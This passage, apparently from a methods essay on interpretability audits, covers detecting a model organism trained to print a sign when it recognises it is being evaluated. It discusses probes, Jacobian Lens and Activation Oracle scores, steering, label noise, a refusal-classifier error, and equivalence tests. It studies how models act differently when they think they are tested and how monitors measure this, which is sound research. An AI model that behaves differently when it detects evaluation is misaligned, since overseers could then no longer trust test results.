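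When its system prompt identified it as one of these models, the organism printed the sign on 99.7% of questions from the MMLU knowledge benchmark and 14.8% of real user conversations. Telling it that it was not being evaluated reduced the rate to below 1% on every test set. The researchers could also raise the rate in steps by adding a test-awareness direction to the organism's activations. On one set of user conversations, this raised the rate from 4.4% to 23.6%. Adding a larger amount raised it to 34.4%, but accuracy on a separate reasoning test fell by about five points. Graded steering like this could supply the known signals for a response curve.

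They then tried to predict the sign from activations that the model computes before printing it. They tested ten linear probes and two newer methods, the Jacobian Lens and an Activation Oracle. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation. All were built on the original model, so none had information about the sign's meaning. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each method just before the model starts reasoning.

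| Test set | Linear probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (planted test cues) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (planted test cues) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The linear probe's median AUROC of 0.661 is within its noise floor. Donnelly and colleagues applied the same layer selection to 12 neutral directions, and the 95th percentile of their AUROCs at this position was 0.692. The probe was also the best of ten, which would raise the floor further. Without the neutral directions, 0.661 might have looked like a modest success. However, the floor is a median over the four test sets, so this comparison doesn't rule out a real signal in the user conversations.

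The high scores on BBH may come from methods detecting the wording of the prompts. The prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

Some of the low scores may come from noise in the labels. Each label comes from one sampled answer, and individual labels can change on resampling even when the overall rate stays similar, which is the evidence the researchers give for using one sample. When they sampled 200 EvalAwareBench prompts eight times, the rate had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. That implies that about two thirds of the variation in the labels comes from random sampling and a third from differences between prompts. For BBH, the same calculation gives about a tenth from sampling. Eight repetitions give only a rough estimate. Even a method that used each prompt's exact probability of producing the sign would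 score well below 1 on EvalAwareBench. A fairer test would sample each prompt several times and predict the share of answers with the sign.

The sign is also an imperfect measure of awareness. In simulated corporate scenarios, the model printed it in only 0.4% of cases, even when told it was being evaluated. Across benchmarks, the model printed it more often on prompts where the original model had remarked that the question looked like a test, but slightly less often where the original model had been suspicious of the user's intentions. The organism is therefore mainly a reference for one model's recognition of exam-like questions.

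Only a comparison with the true labels, or with something close to them, can show that a probe is measuring the wrong thing. Two halves of a dataset will agree closely if the probe responds to the same irrelevant feature in both, and shuffling the labels will still confirm that the result depends on them.

### When nobody knows the classifier's error

Varshney had no such reference for the refusal classifier in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, so he withheld the success rates of his steering experiments on quantized models. The classifier scored 45,000 completions by searching for typical refusal phrases, but nobody had labelled the 200 completions needed to compare it with human judgement. Many of the effects were only a few percentage points, which an unknown classifier bias could easily produce.

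An earlier pilot had shown how large such an error could be. The model appeared to refuse 37.5% of harmless prompts, and Varshney at first thought the classifier was misreading cautious answers. But 23 of the 24 flagged answers he inspected contained "I'm sorry" because the prompts asked for a summary of a passage that was missing. After he fixed the prompts, the apparent refusal rate fell to 5%.

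Human labels might not have caught this, because a person could reasonably agree that the model had declined the request. The harmless prompts served as a control that revealed the fault, because the refusal rate on them should have been close to zero.

Varshney still reported results too large for classifier bias to explain. One steering method produced refusals on nearly all harmless prompts at a strength of 1 and on none at a strength of 4. Before repairing the prompts, he had averaged this method's effect over three strengths, got a negative number, and attributed it to excessive steering. The average described none of the conditions because it combined opposite behaviours, and checking the classifier would not have prevented that mistake.

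### When is it better not to correct?

Correcting an estimate for bias usually makes it noisier, and some decisions don't need an unbiased estimate. In the invented audit, suppose the true difference is 0.3 at one layer. Comparing the largest difference with a threshold from shuffled data detects the effect 68% of the time. Choosing a layer on half of the prompts and testing it on the other half, without swapping the halves, detects it 50% of the time. Both tests have a 5% false alarm rate. The largest difference is a biased estimate of the effect, but the threshold already includes that bias.

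The same reasoning applies to a monitor that flags texts that score above a threshold. If that threshold comes from harmless texts that went through the same processing, subtracting the floor from both the scores and the threshold doesn't change which texts are flagged. Subtracting a separate noisy estimate of the floor from each text's score makes the alarms less reliable.

Ranking works similarly. Suppose two models truly differ by 1.5 points, and each measured score has a standard deviation of 1. If both have the same floor, the uncorrected scores rank them correctly 86% of the time. If the auditor subtracts a separately estimated floor from each score, and those estimates are as noisy as the scores, this falls to 77%. But if the weaker model's floor is one point higher, the uncorrected scores rank the models correctly only 64% of the time, while the corrected scores still do so 77% of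 the time. In this example, correction helps when the weaker model's floor is more than about 0.44 points higher than the stronger model's.

An auditor should therefore compare noise levels, text lengths and sample sizes across groups before deciding whether to use the raw scores. If these match, the raw scores may be better for ranking or raising alarms. If the audit has to report the size of an effect, or whether it is zero, the bias matters even when every group shares it.

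### Why "no effect detected" is not "no effect"

After matching lengths and allowing for the choice of layer, the invented audit detected no difference between the prompt sets. But it had only a 32% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 at one layer, which could be large enough to matter. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 570 prompts in each set instead of 200.

To claim there is no meaningful difference, the auditor must choose in advance the smallest difference that would matter, then show that the data rule out anything larger. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. Assuming a signal at one layer, the audit's upper limit on the difference was about 0.33, so the audit could support a claim that the difference is below 0.4 but not below 0.2. Varshney recommends the phrase "no detected movement" over "preservation" unless a study has run an equivalence test.

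A failure to detect something can also come from the method rather than from too little data. Donnelly and colleagues could not reliably predict the section sign from early activations, but the model's computation determines how likely the sign is to be printed. So the information must be present by the time the model writes the sign, even if it wasn't there earlier or the probes couldn't extract it.
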